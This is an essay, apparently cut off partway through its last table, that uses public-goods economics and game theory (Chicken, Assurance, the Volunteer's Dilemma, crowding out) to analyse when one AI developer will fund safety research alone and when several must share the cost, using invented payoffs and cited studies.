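# AI safety research as a public good: when one developer can supply it alone and when several must contribute

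## What kind of good safety research is

AI safety research produces knowledge of how to make AI systems behave as intended, or how to check that they do. Its main parts are alignment research, which aims to make a system pursue what its developers intend, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model from its internal computations. The companies that train the most capable models (the "developers") can choose to fund this work, but others can use the findings too. Economic theory predicts that a market will supply too little of a good that people can enjoy without paying for it, though the size of the shortfall depends on the kind of good.

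Suppose one developer spends two years and a great deal of money on a way to detect deception inside a model. The method finds a pattern in the model's internal computations that appears when the model gives an answer that contradicts information it has. Once the developer publishes the method, each rival could have a working copy within a few months for a fraction of the original cost. Every developer then has a reason to wait for someone else to solve the next such problem. This is called free-riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it.

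### The knowledge, its use, and the absence of disaster

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a good as rivalrous if one person's consumption of it diminishes what others can consume, as with a grain of rice, and as excludable if someone can keep others from consuming it. The owner of a fenced field can do this, but the buyer of a streetlight can't. Private goods have both properties, and public goods have neither. A good that is excludable but not rivalrous, such as a film in a cinema, is a club good.

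"AI safety" can mean at least three different things, and they don't all fall in the same box.

The knowledge in the paper is non-rivalrous, since the method remains just as useful to the developer that found it if a competitor also builds the detector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the steam engine, where the idea is a public good but any particular engine is rivalrous and excludable. If the developer keeps the method in-house, it is excludable, a club good with one member, until someone publishes or leaks it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that intellectual property can hold back advances in interpretability only for a time, and that these advances eventually influence practice across the field. It bases this on the field's habit of sharing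 open preprints and open-source code. That is reasonable, but habits can change, and how quickly findings leak is an empirical question.

Using the detector on a particular model, by contrast, is rival, because engineers' hours and chips spent on one model can't be spent on another. The resulting safer model is also excludable, because its developer decides who gets access and at what price. This lets the developer collect some of the value of its safety work, but perhaps not all of it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one provider of a language model serves several competing firms. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it isn't fully compensated for the surplus its safety work creates.

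Avoiding an AI catastrophe is a public good in the strict sense. Everyone benefits, including developers that spent nothing on safety, and one person's security doesn't reduce anyone else's.

| What "AI safety" refers to | Rivalrous? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge (how to detect deception) | No | Yes while secret; hardly at all after publication or a leak |
| Its use in a particular model | Yes for staff and chips; largely no for the model's users | Yes |
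| The absence of disaster | No | No |

The rivals who read the paper for free therefore still have to pay to apply it. The knowledge makes a model safer only once the model's developer applies it, and a disaster at a single developer that didn't would affect the others too.

Blomquist and colleagues argue for treating safety as a *global* public good because the company that takes safety measures bears the costs, the benefits spread across borders, and each company or state can hope to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. They report that leading AI scientists from China and the West, meeting in Venice in September 2024, called for the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good.

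They also see risks in calling AI safety a public good. People now tend to treat it as the responsibility of the leading developers and states, which makes it fairly clear who ought to act, and the label can dilute that accountability. It might also discourage private investment, if companies come to expect that they must share the advances they pay for.

Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. Blomquist and colleagues count some items as clearly separable, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms, but they regard technical alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems as tightly coupled with capability. Interpretability falls on both sides, since better tools for reading a model can improve oversight and can also make more sophisticated and riskier applications possible. A developer that expects its interpretability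 research to improve its product has a private reason to fund that research whatever its rivals do, and also to keep the results to itself.

### Four payoffs and three games

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviewed earlier work on problems of this type in AI and found most of it poorly grounded in the social science of collective action. It defines collective action as the actions of two or more agents that combine in some way to achieve a result. Individual and collective interests sometimes align, as with agreeing on a common platform, and sometimes diverge, as they can in a race. De Neufville (2021), summarising the review, adds that interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous. The deception detector is both until it is published.

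Game theory makes the difference between converging and diverging interests exact. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, write the condition as

V_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ V_i(d_i, s_−i) for every player i and every alternative choice d_i,

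where V_i is player i's payoff, s_i is its choice and s_−i stands for the choices of everyone else. An equilibrium can be bad for all concerned. The condition only rules out a gain from moving alone.

With two developers, each of which either contributes to a piece of research or doesn't, four payoffs are enough. The letters come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), where they stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker:

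- T goes to a developer that free-rides while the other contributes.
- R goes to each developer when both contribute.
- S goes to a developer that contributes alone.
- P goes to each developer when neither contributes.

The order in which a developer ranks these four outcomes determines which game it is in.

In a **Prisoner's Dilemma**, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Each developer does better by not contributing, whether the other contributes (T > R) or not (P > S). The only equilibrium is therefore for neither to contribute, although both would be better off if both contributed (R > P).

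**Chicken** swaps the last two payoffs, so T > R > S > P. Each developer would still rather have the other do the research, but the worst outcome is now that neither does it. There are two equilibria in which neither developer randomizes. In each, exactly one developer contributes, and the difficulty is settling which one.

In an **Assurance game**, R is highest and S is lowest, with T and P in between. Each developer wants to contribute if the other does and to stay out if the other stays out, so both contributing and neither contributing are equilibria. A developer isn't tempted to free-ride on a partner that contributes, but it may stay out for fear of contributing alone.

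An invented example makes the orderings easier to see. It has up to five developers, and a completed research result is worth 10 to each of them. These figures, like the costs that go with them, are made-up numbers and estimate nothing about real research. Take just two of the developers:

| The research programme | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves; each developer can do one at a cost of 6; half the result is worth 5 to each | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
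| The whole costs 6; one developer can do it alone, and two would split the bill | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | Chicken |
| Two halves; each developer can do one at a cost of 6; half the result is worth nothing | 0 | 4 | −6 | 0 | Assurance |

The top and bottom rows have the same costs and the same value for a complete result. They differ only in whether half a result is useful. A developer is tempted to free-ride on its rival's half only when that half is useful on its own. The middle row is Chicken because producing the whole result alone costs a developer less than the result is worth to it. Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward brought out this possibility in their work on lumpy goods.

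### How contributions combine

The usual theory assumes that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. As Arce and Sandler recount, the economist Jack Hirshleifer extended it in 1983 to goods that depend on the smallest contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). A lumpy good needs another rule because it yields little or nothing until contributions reach a threshold. Below, x_i is developer i's contribution, X is the amount of the good that everyone gets, and c is the threshold.

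| Rule | Formula | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n | Developers add cases of model misbehaviour to a shared collection |
| Maximum (best-shot) | X = max x_i | Everyone copies the most accurate deception detector |
| Minimum (weakest-link) | X = min x_i | Every developer checks its models before release, and the laxest check sets the risk for all |
| Threshold (lumpy) | X = 1 if x_1 + … + x_n ≥ c, otherwise 0 | A survey of a model's mechanisms is useful only once it leaves no important part unread |

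The detector falls under two of these rules. Finding the method is close to best-shot, since one good paper is enough for everybody. Using it to prevent a disaster is closer to weakest-link. Blomquist and colleagues divide the field similarly. They suggest fundamental advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as a best-shot case, and basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link case. Anyone who claims that "AI safety" as a whole is one or the other is probably failing to separate the knowledge from its use.

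Real cases also fall between the pure types. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight: X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n. X is the sum if every weight is one, the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, and the maximum if the largest has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Arce and Sandler call the goods in between weaker-link and better-shot. Their example of a better-shot good is the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, where the second-best effort still benefited others. Deception detectors could easily be better-shot goods too, if the second-best detector catches some of what the best one misses.

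The rule goes a long way toward settling the game, but Arce and Sandler show that the game also depends on how much the first unit of contribution achieves by itself. In two of their examples, both weaker-link, a unit costs its contributor 2, and one unit from each player brings each a benefit of 4. In one example, a single unit on its own brings a benefit of 2, so a lone contributor breaks even, and one unit from each is among the equilibria. In the other, that benefit is 3, so a lone contributor comes out 1 ahead while the free-rider gets 3. With a choice of one unit or none, the players are then in a game of Chicken.

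Some experimental evidence suggests that the rule affects how people behave. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute in sequence under the sum, the minimum and the maximum. Theory predicts the least free-riding under the minimum and the most under the maximum, and their results strongly confirmed this. The result is discouraging for safety research that consists of one-off discoveries, though people in an experiment are very different from companies with research budgets.

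*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows the same dependence for harms. It describes a two-player game about whether to start a process in which AI systems improve themselves, where r is the level of risk. At r = 3/2, if the risks from the two players add up, starting the process is harmful even from the individual player's point of view. If the risks don't add up, the same r produces a Stag Hunt, another name for the Assurance game. Each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but once one has gone ahead, the other no longer prevents anything by holding back.

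What kind of good a piece of safety research is depends mostly on whether partial work is useful and whether one developer has the resources to do all of it.

If partial research is useful, each developer weighs the cost of one more unit against its own benefit from it. When that benefit is smaller than the cost, but the benefit to all developers together is larger, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. It isn't obvious how much safety research fits this pattern. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) leaves open what mix of incremental and primary research AI safety will need, but treats spillovers (benefits that reach others without payment) and fixed upfront costs as strong grounds to suspect that exploratory safety research is in short supply.

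If partial work has no value, it matters whether a single developer can complete the work alone. Having enough money isn't sufficient, because the developer must also gain by doing so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If one buys it alone, that person loses 50 while the other gains 100. If they split the price, each gains 25. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the good is lumpy and one person could buy it alone. If neither can pay more than 75 and payments aren't refunded, a lone payment buys nothing, and the game becomes Assurance. If the price is instead 80 and either person can pay all of it, the game becomes Chicken, because the station is worth buying alone.

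The answers also matter for policy. Blomquist and colleagues point out that it may waste time and resources to make an international agreement on something a single organisation can do effectively, or to focus on individual firms when a safety measure can't work without coordination.

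## When every unit of research helps: continuous contributions

Some safety research is what economists call a continuous good, meaning that every extra unit of contribution yields some extra benefit. For example, each case that a developer adds to a shared collection of model misbehaviour lets others test for one more kind of failure, even if nobody adds another. The standard theory of who contributes to such goods draws on *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In this theory, each party takes the others' contributions as given and stops contributing when another unit would cost it more than the unit is worth to it.

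### Constant returns

Suppose that in the invented example of five developers, the completed result, worth 10 to each, consists of 25 equal units of work. A unit costs 1 and is worth 0.4 to every developer. A developer that pays for a unit therefore loses 0.6 overall, while the group gets 2.0. If each paid for five units, each would spend 5 and receive 10. But any one of them could drop out, saving 5 and losing only 2 in benefits, whatever the others did. So nobody pays, and the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma with five players.

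Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, show that with constant returns each party gives either everything it can or nothing, whatever the others give. Only the value of a unit to each developer matters. If it is below 0.2, the five developers together get back less than the unit costs, and the research isn't worth doing. Between 0.2 and 1, the group gains but the contributor loses. Above 1, the contributor gains too, so everyone contributes. Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls this last case the privileged game and points out that it involves no dilemma.

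People don't always behave as the theory predicts. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell describe experiments in which Marwell let high school students and others put money into a fund, which he doubled and divided equally among the group. In a group of five, each unit contributed would return 0.4 to each member. Participants gave much more than economic theory predicts, though less than would have been best for the group. Only economics graduate students behaved as predicted. This is a guess, but a company with a finance department may well behave more like the economics students than the high school students.

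### Diminishing returns

Oliver and colleagues think constant returns are uncommon. A developer probably learns more from the first hundred cases of misbehaviour than from the tenth hundred. To represent this, let X be the total amount of research, and suppose it is worth 4 ln(1 + X) to each developer, where ln is the natural logarithm. This curve keeps rising but gets flatter. A little more research is then worth 4/(1 + X) per unit to each developer, and a unit still costs 1.

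- A developer stops paying when 4/(1 + X) = 1, which gives X = 3.
- The group does best when 5 × 4/(1 + X) = 1, which gives X = 19.

The developers fund 3 units between them, although 19 would be best for the group. A fourth unit would be worth about 4.5 to all five together but only about 0.9 to each, so no developer will pay the 1 it costs. After costs, the five together are about 16 worse off than they would be with 19 units.

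The total is always 3 units, but the model doesn't determine who pays for them. One developer could fund all three, or each could fund 0.6. (Bergstrom and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under very weak assumptions, but this example falls just outside them because a developer's wealth has no effect on how much research it wants.) Three units are worth about 5.5 to each developer, so any one of them would rather pay 3 for all three than go without, but would much prefer that someone else pay. The developers are therefore playing Chicken over the first three units and a Prisoner's Dilemma over the next sixteen.

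When developers have unequal stakes, the one with the most at stake can end up funding all the research. Suppose one developer values research at 8 ln(1 + X), perhaps because it has more revenue to lose after a scandal or because its leaders worry more about catastrophe. It keeps paying until 8/(1 + X) = 1, so it funds 7 units. The other four developers then pay nothing, because another unit is worth only about half its cost to each of them. The best total for the group is now 23 units, 16 more than the one developer funds.

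Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough to provide the good even if it pays the whole cost. The five equal developers are privileged by that definition too, since any of them would buy three units alone. Heckathorn's privileged game is stricter, because everyone in it wants to contribute. Olson also described the "exploitation of the great by the small", in which those with the most at stake pay and the rest benefit for free. Oliver and colleagues recount a real case in which an industrialist was willing to pay $27,000 to lobby for a tax change worth $15 million to him and $150 million to others.

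The order in which developers pay can also matter. Suppose the large developer can afford only 5 units. If it pays first, the others see 5 units done and add nothing, so the total is 5. If the others go first and fund 3, the large developer adds 4 and the total is 7. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, having the most interested members contribute first reduced the total by as much as 20 to 30 percent compared with the reverse order. But the most interested are the most likely to go first, and a small developer that understands this has a reason to wait.

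### When a grant replaces the developers' own spending

Now suppose an outside donor pays for 2 units of research in the case with five equal developers. The developers still want a total of 3, whoever pays for it, so they fund 1 unit instead of 3 and the total doesn't change. The donor has in effect given the developers the cost of 2 units to spend on something else. Economists call this crowding out, a fall in one party's contribution caused by a rise in another's. A grant for 5 units would reduce the developers' spending to zero and bring the total to 5, only 2 more than they would have funded without it.

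The result also holds for functions other than the logarithm. Bergstrom and colleagues show that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total unchanged, while a larger one can alter it by changing who contributes. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) show similarly that when a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the good, the total stays the same until private contributions reach zero. A donor's grant is new money rather than a tax on the developers, so in a more general model the developers might spend part of what they save on additional research.

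Measured crowding out is much weaker, at least in charitable giving. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) cites studies in which private giving fell by only 5 to 28 cents for each extra dollar of government money. One explanation is that people enjoy giving for its own sake. Another is that a person's own contribution is worth more to them than someone else's. The second could easily apply to a developer, since in-house research trains its staff and earns it credit with customers and regulators.

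A third explanation, from Chung, is that donors care about different things. In Chung's simplest example, two citizens each give only to the cause they care about more, neither can free-ride on the other, and both causes get the ideal amount of money. Chung acknowledges that this result is extreme, and free-riding returns once several people favour the same cause. Barbieri and Malueg find that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one when contributors have private information.

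### Safety work with a commercial motive

Developers have commercial reasons to fund some safety research, since it protects their reputations and helps prevent harm that leads to lawsuits or regulation. A developer that cares only about profit will fund safety until the last dollar spent on it earns as much as a dollar spent on making its models more capable. Some people in AI safety conclude that donors achieve almost nothing by paying for commercially useful safety work, because the developers would have done it anyway.

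This is the crowding-out result in another form. The cost of 1 stands for what the developer would have earned by spending the money on capabilities, and 4 ln(1 + X) stands for the commercial value of safety research. A grant of 2 then leaves the total at 3.

The argument depends on outside work closely substituting for the developers' own. Suppose a unit of outside work does only half as much for a developer's commercial aims as a unit of its own, perhaps because the donor chose the project for its bearing on catastrophic risk. The grant of 2 then replaces only 1 unit of the developers' spending, so they fund 2 units and the total rises from 3 to 4. The grant might even increase their spending if the two kinds of work complement each other. For example, a public collection of test cases could make it worthwhile for a developer to build a detector that it couldn't otherwise test.

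Crowding out also requires that developers are still funding this kind of work. If a line of research is worth only 0.8 ln(1 + X) to each developer, even the first unit is worth less to each than it costs, so none of them pays for it. The group would still gain from having 3 units. A grant of 2 adds the full 2, since there is no private spending for it to replace. People who make the crowding-out argument largely accept this exception, and apply the argument much less to existential-risk research with little commercial use.

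Even when both conditions hold, the developers would have funded only the first three units. Units four to nineteen are commercially useful to every developer, but none will pay for them. There can therefore be a serious shortage even when crowding out is complete, and a donor that can take the total past 3 still achieves something. How much a grant adds depends on commercial conditions. If a public incident raised the value of safety research from 4 ln(1 + X) to 5 ln(1 + X), the developers would fund 4 units themselves, and a grant of 4 that used to add one unit would add none.

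The argument is a good reason to avoid small grants for work that developers already fund heavily, but it does little to justify dismissing everything a developer might find useful. Evidence from charities suggests crowding out could be partial even for these small grants, though that evidence comes from households, which are a weak guide to how companies behave.

### How large the shortfall might be

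The best total in the example is 19 only because of the invented numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, attempts a real estimate of what society should spend. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. The risk is a single event at the end of a period of about ten years. The best level of spending satisfies

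s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The remaining risk is δ, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

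The main calculation assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that spending an entire year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%, and that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

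In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* also uses standard cost-benefit analysis and reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophic risks in general.

Jones's estimate is better evidence that a shortfall exists than of its size. The 65.1% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody knows how much risk a given amount of money would remove. The spending also isn't all research, since Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrower AI systems as other possible ways to reduce the risk. But the calculation includes everyone's lives, just as the figure of 19 includes every developer's benefit, and a developer setting its own budget has no commercial reason to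 consider everyone.

### When returns rise before they fall

Jones assumes that the first dollar reduces the risk more than any later one. Research can also start slowly, for example if a team has to build tools before it can find anything. According to Oliver and colleagues, economists usually assume an S-shaped curve, on which returns are low at first, then high, then low again.

Their example is calling city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70% and the third to 80%. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls raise the chance to only 1% and the next 20 to 10%, but another 20 raise it to 90%. Residents there have little reason to make the early calls, so nobody calls, although a single landlord who owned the whole area might make all 60.

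Oliver and colleagues suggest that most actual contributions go to goods with diminishing returns, while most opportunities for collective action have high start-up costs and come to nothing. If safety research is similar, judging the field by its existing projects will make it seem more incremental than it could be. In *Beyond Public and Private*, Siddarth, Prewitt and Weyl assert, without giving evidence, that AI safety is "supermodular", meaning that contributions are worth more in combination.

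When the curve is S-shaped, the game changes as the work progresses. Suppose the result worth 10 to each developer takes five blocks of work, which cost 2 each. The blocks are worth 1, 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 1 to every developer, in order of completion. Two developers can each do one more block and don't look further ahead. The table uses the same four payoffs as before, but counts only gains from that point on.

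| Blocks already done | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Assurance |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | Privileged game |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

This fits Heckathorn's general account, in which steeply rising returns turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into an Assurance game. Oliver and Marwell summarise his results as showing that diminishing returns produce Chicken and that the Prisoner's Dilemma occupies a fairly small part of the range of possible games. In the example, the work may never start. If it does, it stops after three blocks, although the last two blocks would cost 4 and be worth 12.5 to the five developers together.

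A developer that looks further ahead might start alone. It loses 1 on the first block, but if others then do the next two, it will have received 7.5 for an outlay of 2. However, the others might not follow, and each developer would still prefer someone else to go first. Two developers can remove that risk by agreeing to do the first two blocks together, since each then gains 3. Centola (2013) builds on this line of work with a model in which small local coalitions start collective action in a large group.

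The effect of a grant also depends on its timing. A grant of 2 at the start pays for the first block and gives the developers reason to add two more, which they might otherwise never have begun. If the same grant comes after the second block, it replaces a block that one of the developers would have paid for. If it comes after the third, it adds only one block.

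## When one developer can supply the result alone

Some research is a lumpy good, like the bridge in Fennell's *Slices and Lumps* (2019), which is useless if one section is missing. In 1982 the political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward argued that lumpy goods often produce a game of Chicken, although people often assume that every shortage of a public good is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, quotes one of their environmental examples, in which people can exploit a lake or a fishery up to some critical level without doing it much harm, but its value collapses beyond that level. Suppose two factories discharge waste into a lake that can absorb the waste of one but not of both. If each values the lake at more than the cost of treatment, they are playing Chicken, because each would most like to go on discharging while the other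 pays for treatment, but would pay rather than lose the lake if the other refused.

A single contribution can decide whether a lumpy good exists at all, which is not true of a continuous good. Hovi thinks this makes lumpy goods somewhat easier to supply, and Fennell takes a similar view. Hovi also gives an exception. Fish are rivalrous, so if a hundred fleets share a fishery, the fleet that saves it gets only a small part of the benefit and may not bother. Research findings don't get used up, so a developer's reason to fund a result alone is as strong with five developers as with two, at least before considering competition between them.

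### The game for two developers

In the Chicken case of the invented example, the result costs 6 and is worth 10 to each developer, and the developers split the cost if both fund it. In the full payoff table, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B funds | B doesn't fund |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds** | 7, 7 | 4, 10 |
| **A doesn't fund** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

If B funds the research, A gets 10 by staying out and 7 by sharing the cost, so A stays out. If B doesn't fund it, A gets 4 by paying for all of it and 0 by staying out, so A pays. The same is true of B. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither developer randomizes, and in each of them exactly one developer funds the research.

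The two developers' payoffs add up to 14 in every cell except the last. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both equilibria therefore give the highest total in the table, and the developers disagree only about who should supply the result. The danger is that they end up in the last cell while trying to settle that disagreement.

Splitting the bill doesn't encourage both to contribute, as Hovi shows with a group of fishermen who want a lighthouse. Once one fisherman has agreed to pay, the lighthouse will be built, and anyone else who joins in only takes over part of the cost. A fisherman's contribution affects whether it is built only if nobody else contributes, and then he has to pay for all of it. As with the radio station, the game is therefore Chicken only if each fisherman values the lighthouse at more than its whole cost.

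### Committing not to contribute

In the original game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Developers have a similar incentive. If A makes itself unable to fund the research, B gets 4 by funding it and 0 otherwise, so B funds it and A gets 10.

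But B can bind itself too. If both do, nobody does the research and both get 0. If neither does, they are back in the original game, where each gets 7 if they share the cost or are equally likely to end up paying it. If only one does, it gets 10 and the other gets 4. The payoffs are in the same order as before, so the developers are now playing Chicken over whether to commit themselves. This is the paradox of commitment: each developer gains by binding itself not to contribute, but if they all do, they lose the good.

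A developer can't commit itself to not funding safety research just by announcing it, because its rivals would expect it to give in if they held out. It has to make reversing the decision slow or expensive. For example, it could dissolve its interpretability team, which would take a year to replace. It could also move its alignment researchers to product work and sign contracts that commit its computing power to training and customers for the next two years.

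Rivals also have to know about the commitment. They will probably hear about a dissolved team, since its researchers will be looking for jobs, but they may not hear about a decision to allocate chips elsewhere. A hidden commitment is the worst kind, because it prevents the developer from stepping in and gives no one else a reason to do so.

A developer might close a team to save money, with no intent to disadvantage its rivals, and the effect on them would be much the same. If two developers close their teams in the same quarter, each assuming that the other will continue the research, the result is the bottom right cell of the table. Companies can usually reverse such decisions eventually, so the loss may be a delay of a year or two, though how serious that is depends on what happens in the meantime.

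Commitments can also help if they are conditional. Hovi describes how Saudi Arabia and Kuwait said in 1986 that they would help keep the oil price up only if other exporters did too. If the others believed this, each would know that the price depended on its own cooperation, and the game would become an Assurance game. In the example, A could commit to paying 3 if B pays 3, and nothing otherwise. B would then get 7 by paying and 0 by refusing. If both developers make this conditional promise, they share the cost, whereas two unconditional refusals leave them with nothing. A would still prefer the unconditional refusal if it were confident that B would give in.

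### The Volunteer's Dilemma

Developers may not be able to split the cost, because each could start its own project without knowing about the other's. From here on, every developer that contributes pays the full 6, and a second project adds no benefit. This is the Volunteer's Dilemma, which Diekmann used in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) to study situations where one person's action is enough for everyone. A volunteer gets 4 whatever the others do. A developer that doesn't volunteer gets 10 if someone else does and 0 if nobody does.

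With five developers, there are five equilibria in which exactly one volunteers, and the game doesn't determine which developer that is. If the developers are alike and can't coordinate, it makes sense to look at the equilibrium in which each volunteers with the same probability.

Let n be the number of developers and q the probability that any one of them doesn't volunteer.

- Volunteering gives 10 − 6 = 4 for certain.
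- Not volunteering gives 10 × (1 − q^(n−1)), because it pays 10 unless all of the other n − 1 developers hold back too.

A developer will randomize only if volunteering and not volunteering are equally good. If each of the n developers has probability q of not volunteering, this means q^(n−1) = 0.6, so q = 0.6^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody volunteers is q^n, which is 0.6^(n/(n−1)). For other costs and benefits, the cost divided by the benefit replaces 0.6.

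| Developers | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

As the number of developers grows, each one volunteers less often, and the research becomes less likely to happen at all, even though there are more potential volunteers. A developer is willing to randomize only if there is a 0.6 chance that none of the others will volunteer, however many others there are. The research fails if this developer doesn't volunteer either. With more developers, each one becomes almost certain not to volunteer, so the chance of failure rises toward 0.6.

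*Let George Do It* describes how large groups ought to have an advantage, because one member's action can benefit a group of any size, but each member of a large group finds it easier to leave the job to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Hovi cites Henry Hamburger's observation that the more people believe someone else will volunteer, the less true that belief becomes.

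Each developer's average payoff in this equilibrium is only 4, the same as it would get by volunteering every time. Five developers therefore get a total of 20 on average, when they could have had 44 by agreeing on a single volunteer.

If developers that volunteered together could split the cost of 6, the chance that nobody volunteers would fall to about 0.18 with two developers and 0.32 with five. It would still rise with the number of developers.

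*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) argues, counterintuitively, that increasing the damage from failure also makes the good more likely to be supplied. Suppose that each developer loses 10 if nobody does the research, instead of getting 0. The ratio falls from 0.6 to 6/20, or 0.3, and the chance of failure falls from 0.36 to 0.09 with two developers and from 0.53 to about 0.22 with five. The developers' average payoff is still 4. I would be wary of applying this to AI, though, because a failure would also harm many people who had no part in the decision.

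The symmetric equilibrium is a rough guide at best, because five AI companies would know who the others are and their research directors don't choose projects at random. Its probabilities are better read as each developer's uncertainty about what the others will do. If developers announced their plans and stuck to them, most of that uncertainty would disappear, and one of the equilibria with a single volunteer would become much more likely.

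### Waiting for someone else to go first

In the cases so far, each developer decides only once whether to work on a problem. But a developer that sees nobody working on it can change its mind next month. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) examines the private supply of a public good in this kind of setting, where each party decides how long to wait for someone else to act. Somebody eventually does the work, but everyone benefits later than they could have.

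Suppose the result is worth 10 whenever it arrives, but every developer loses 1 for each month without it. A developer that waits a little longer bears that loss, but saves the 6 it would have spent on funding if another developer funds the research first. It is indifferent between funding now and waiting only if the others fund the research at a combined rate of 1/6 per month, because the expected saving is then 1/6 of 6, or 1 per month, which equals the loss from delay.

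With two developers, each gives in and does the research at a rate of 1/6 per month. Their combined rate is 1/3, so the average wait is 3 months. With five developers, any four must have a combined rate of 1/6, so the rate for all five is 5/24 and the average wait is 4.8 months. The average payoff is again 4 each. The developers lose as much by waiting as they lost before from the chance that nobody would do the research.

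This version works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) separates cases by whether players observe each other's behaviour. When they do, their strategies become decisions about how long to wait. If alignment projects are secret, a developer cannot know whether it can stop waiting, and two developers might each pay the 6. Announcing a project early would prevent that, but it would also tell the other developers that they don't need to do the work themselves.

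The constant cost of 1 per month is probably the least realistic part of the example. Going without a way to detect deception might do very little harm for several years and then a great deal once models are capable enough. In that case, developers would have little reason to hurry early on, even if the research takes years.

### What happens in the laboratory

In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer found heavy free-riding on best-shot goods. These goods pose nearly the same problem as the Volunteer's Dilemma, because a second contribution adds nothing unless it is bigger than the first. The order of play may partly explain the free-riding, since a player who goes first and gives nothing has in effect committed to not contributing. In the two-developer example, the first player should decline and get 10, leaving the second to contribute and get 4.

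*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the effect of group size. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Everyone in a group received 1 if at least one member volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, which was a quarter of the 0.8 each member gained from having a volunteer, compared with 60% in the developers' example.

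The participants volunteered less often in larger groups, as theory predicts. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as groups got larger, whereas theory predicts that they become more common. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model that adds random noise to people's choices, so that they usually, but not always, pick the better option. A textbook chapter, *Application*, reanalysed the data and estimated almost the same model. The table compares standard theory with this fitted model. The last two columns are calculated from the volunteer rates, assuming that group members choose independently.

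| Group size | Volunteer rate, theory | Volunteer rate, fitted | Nobody volunteers, theory | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
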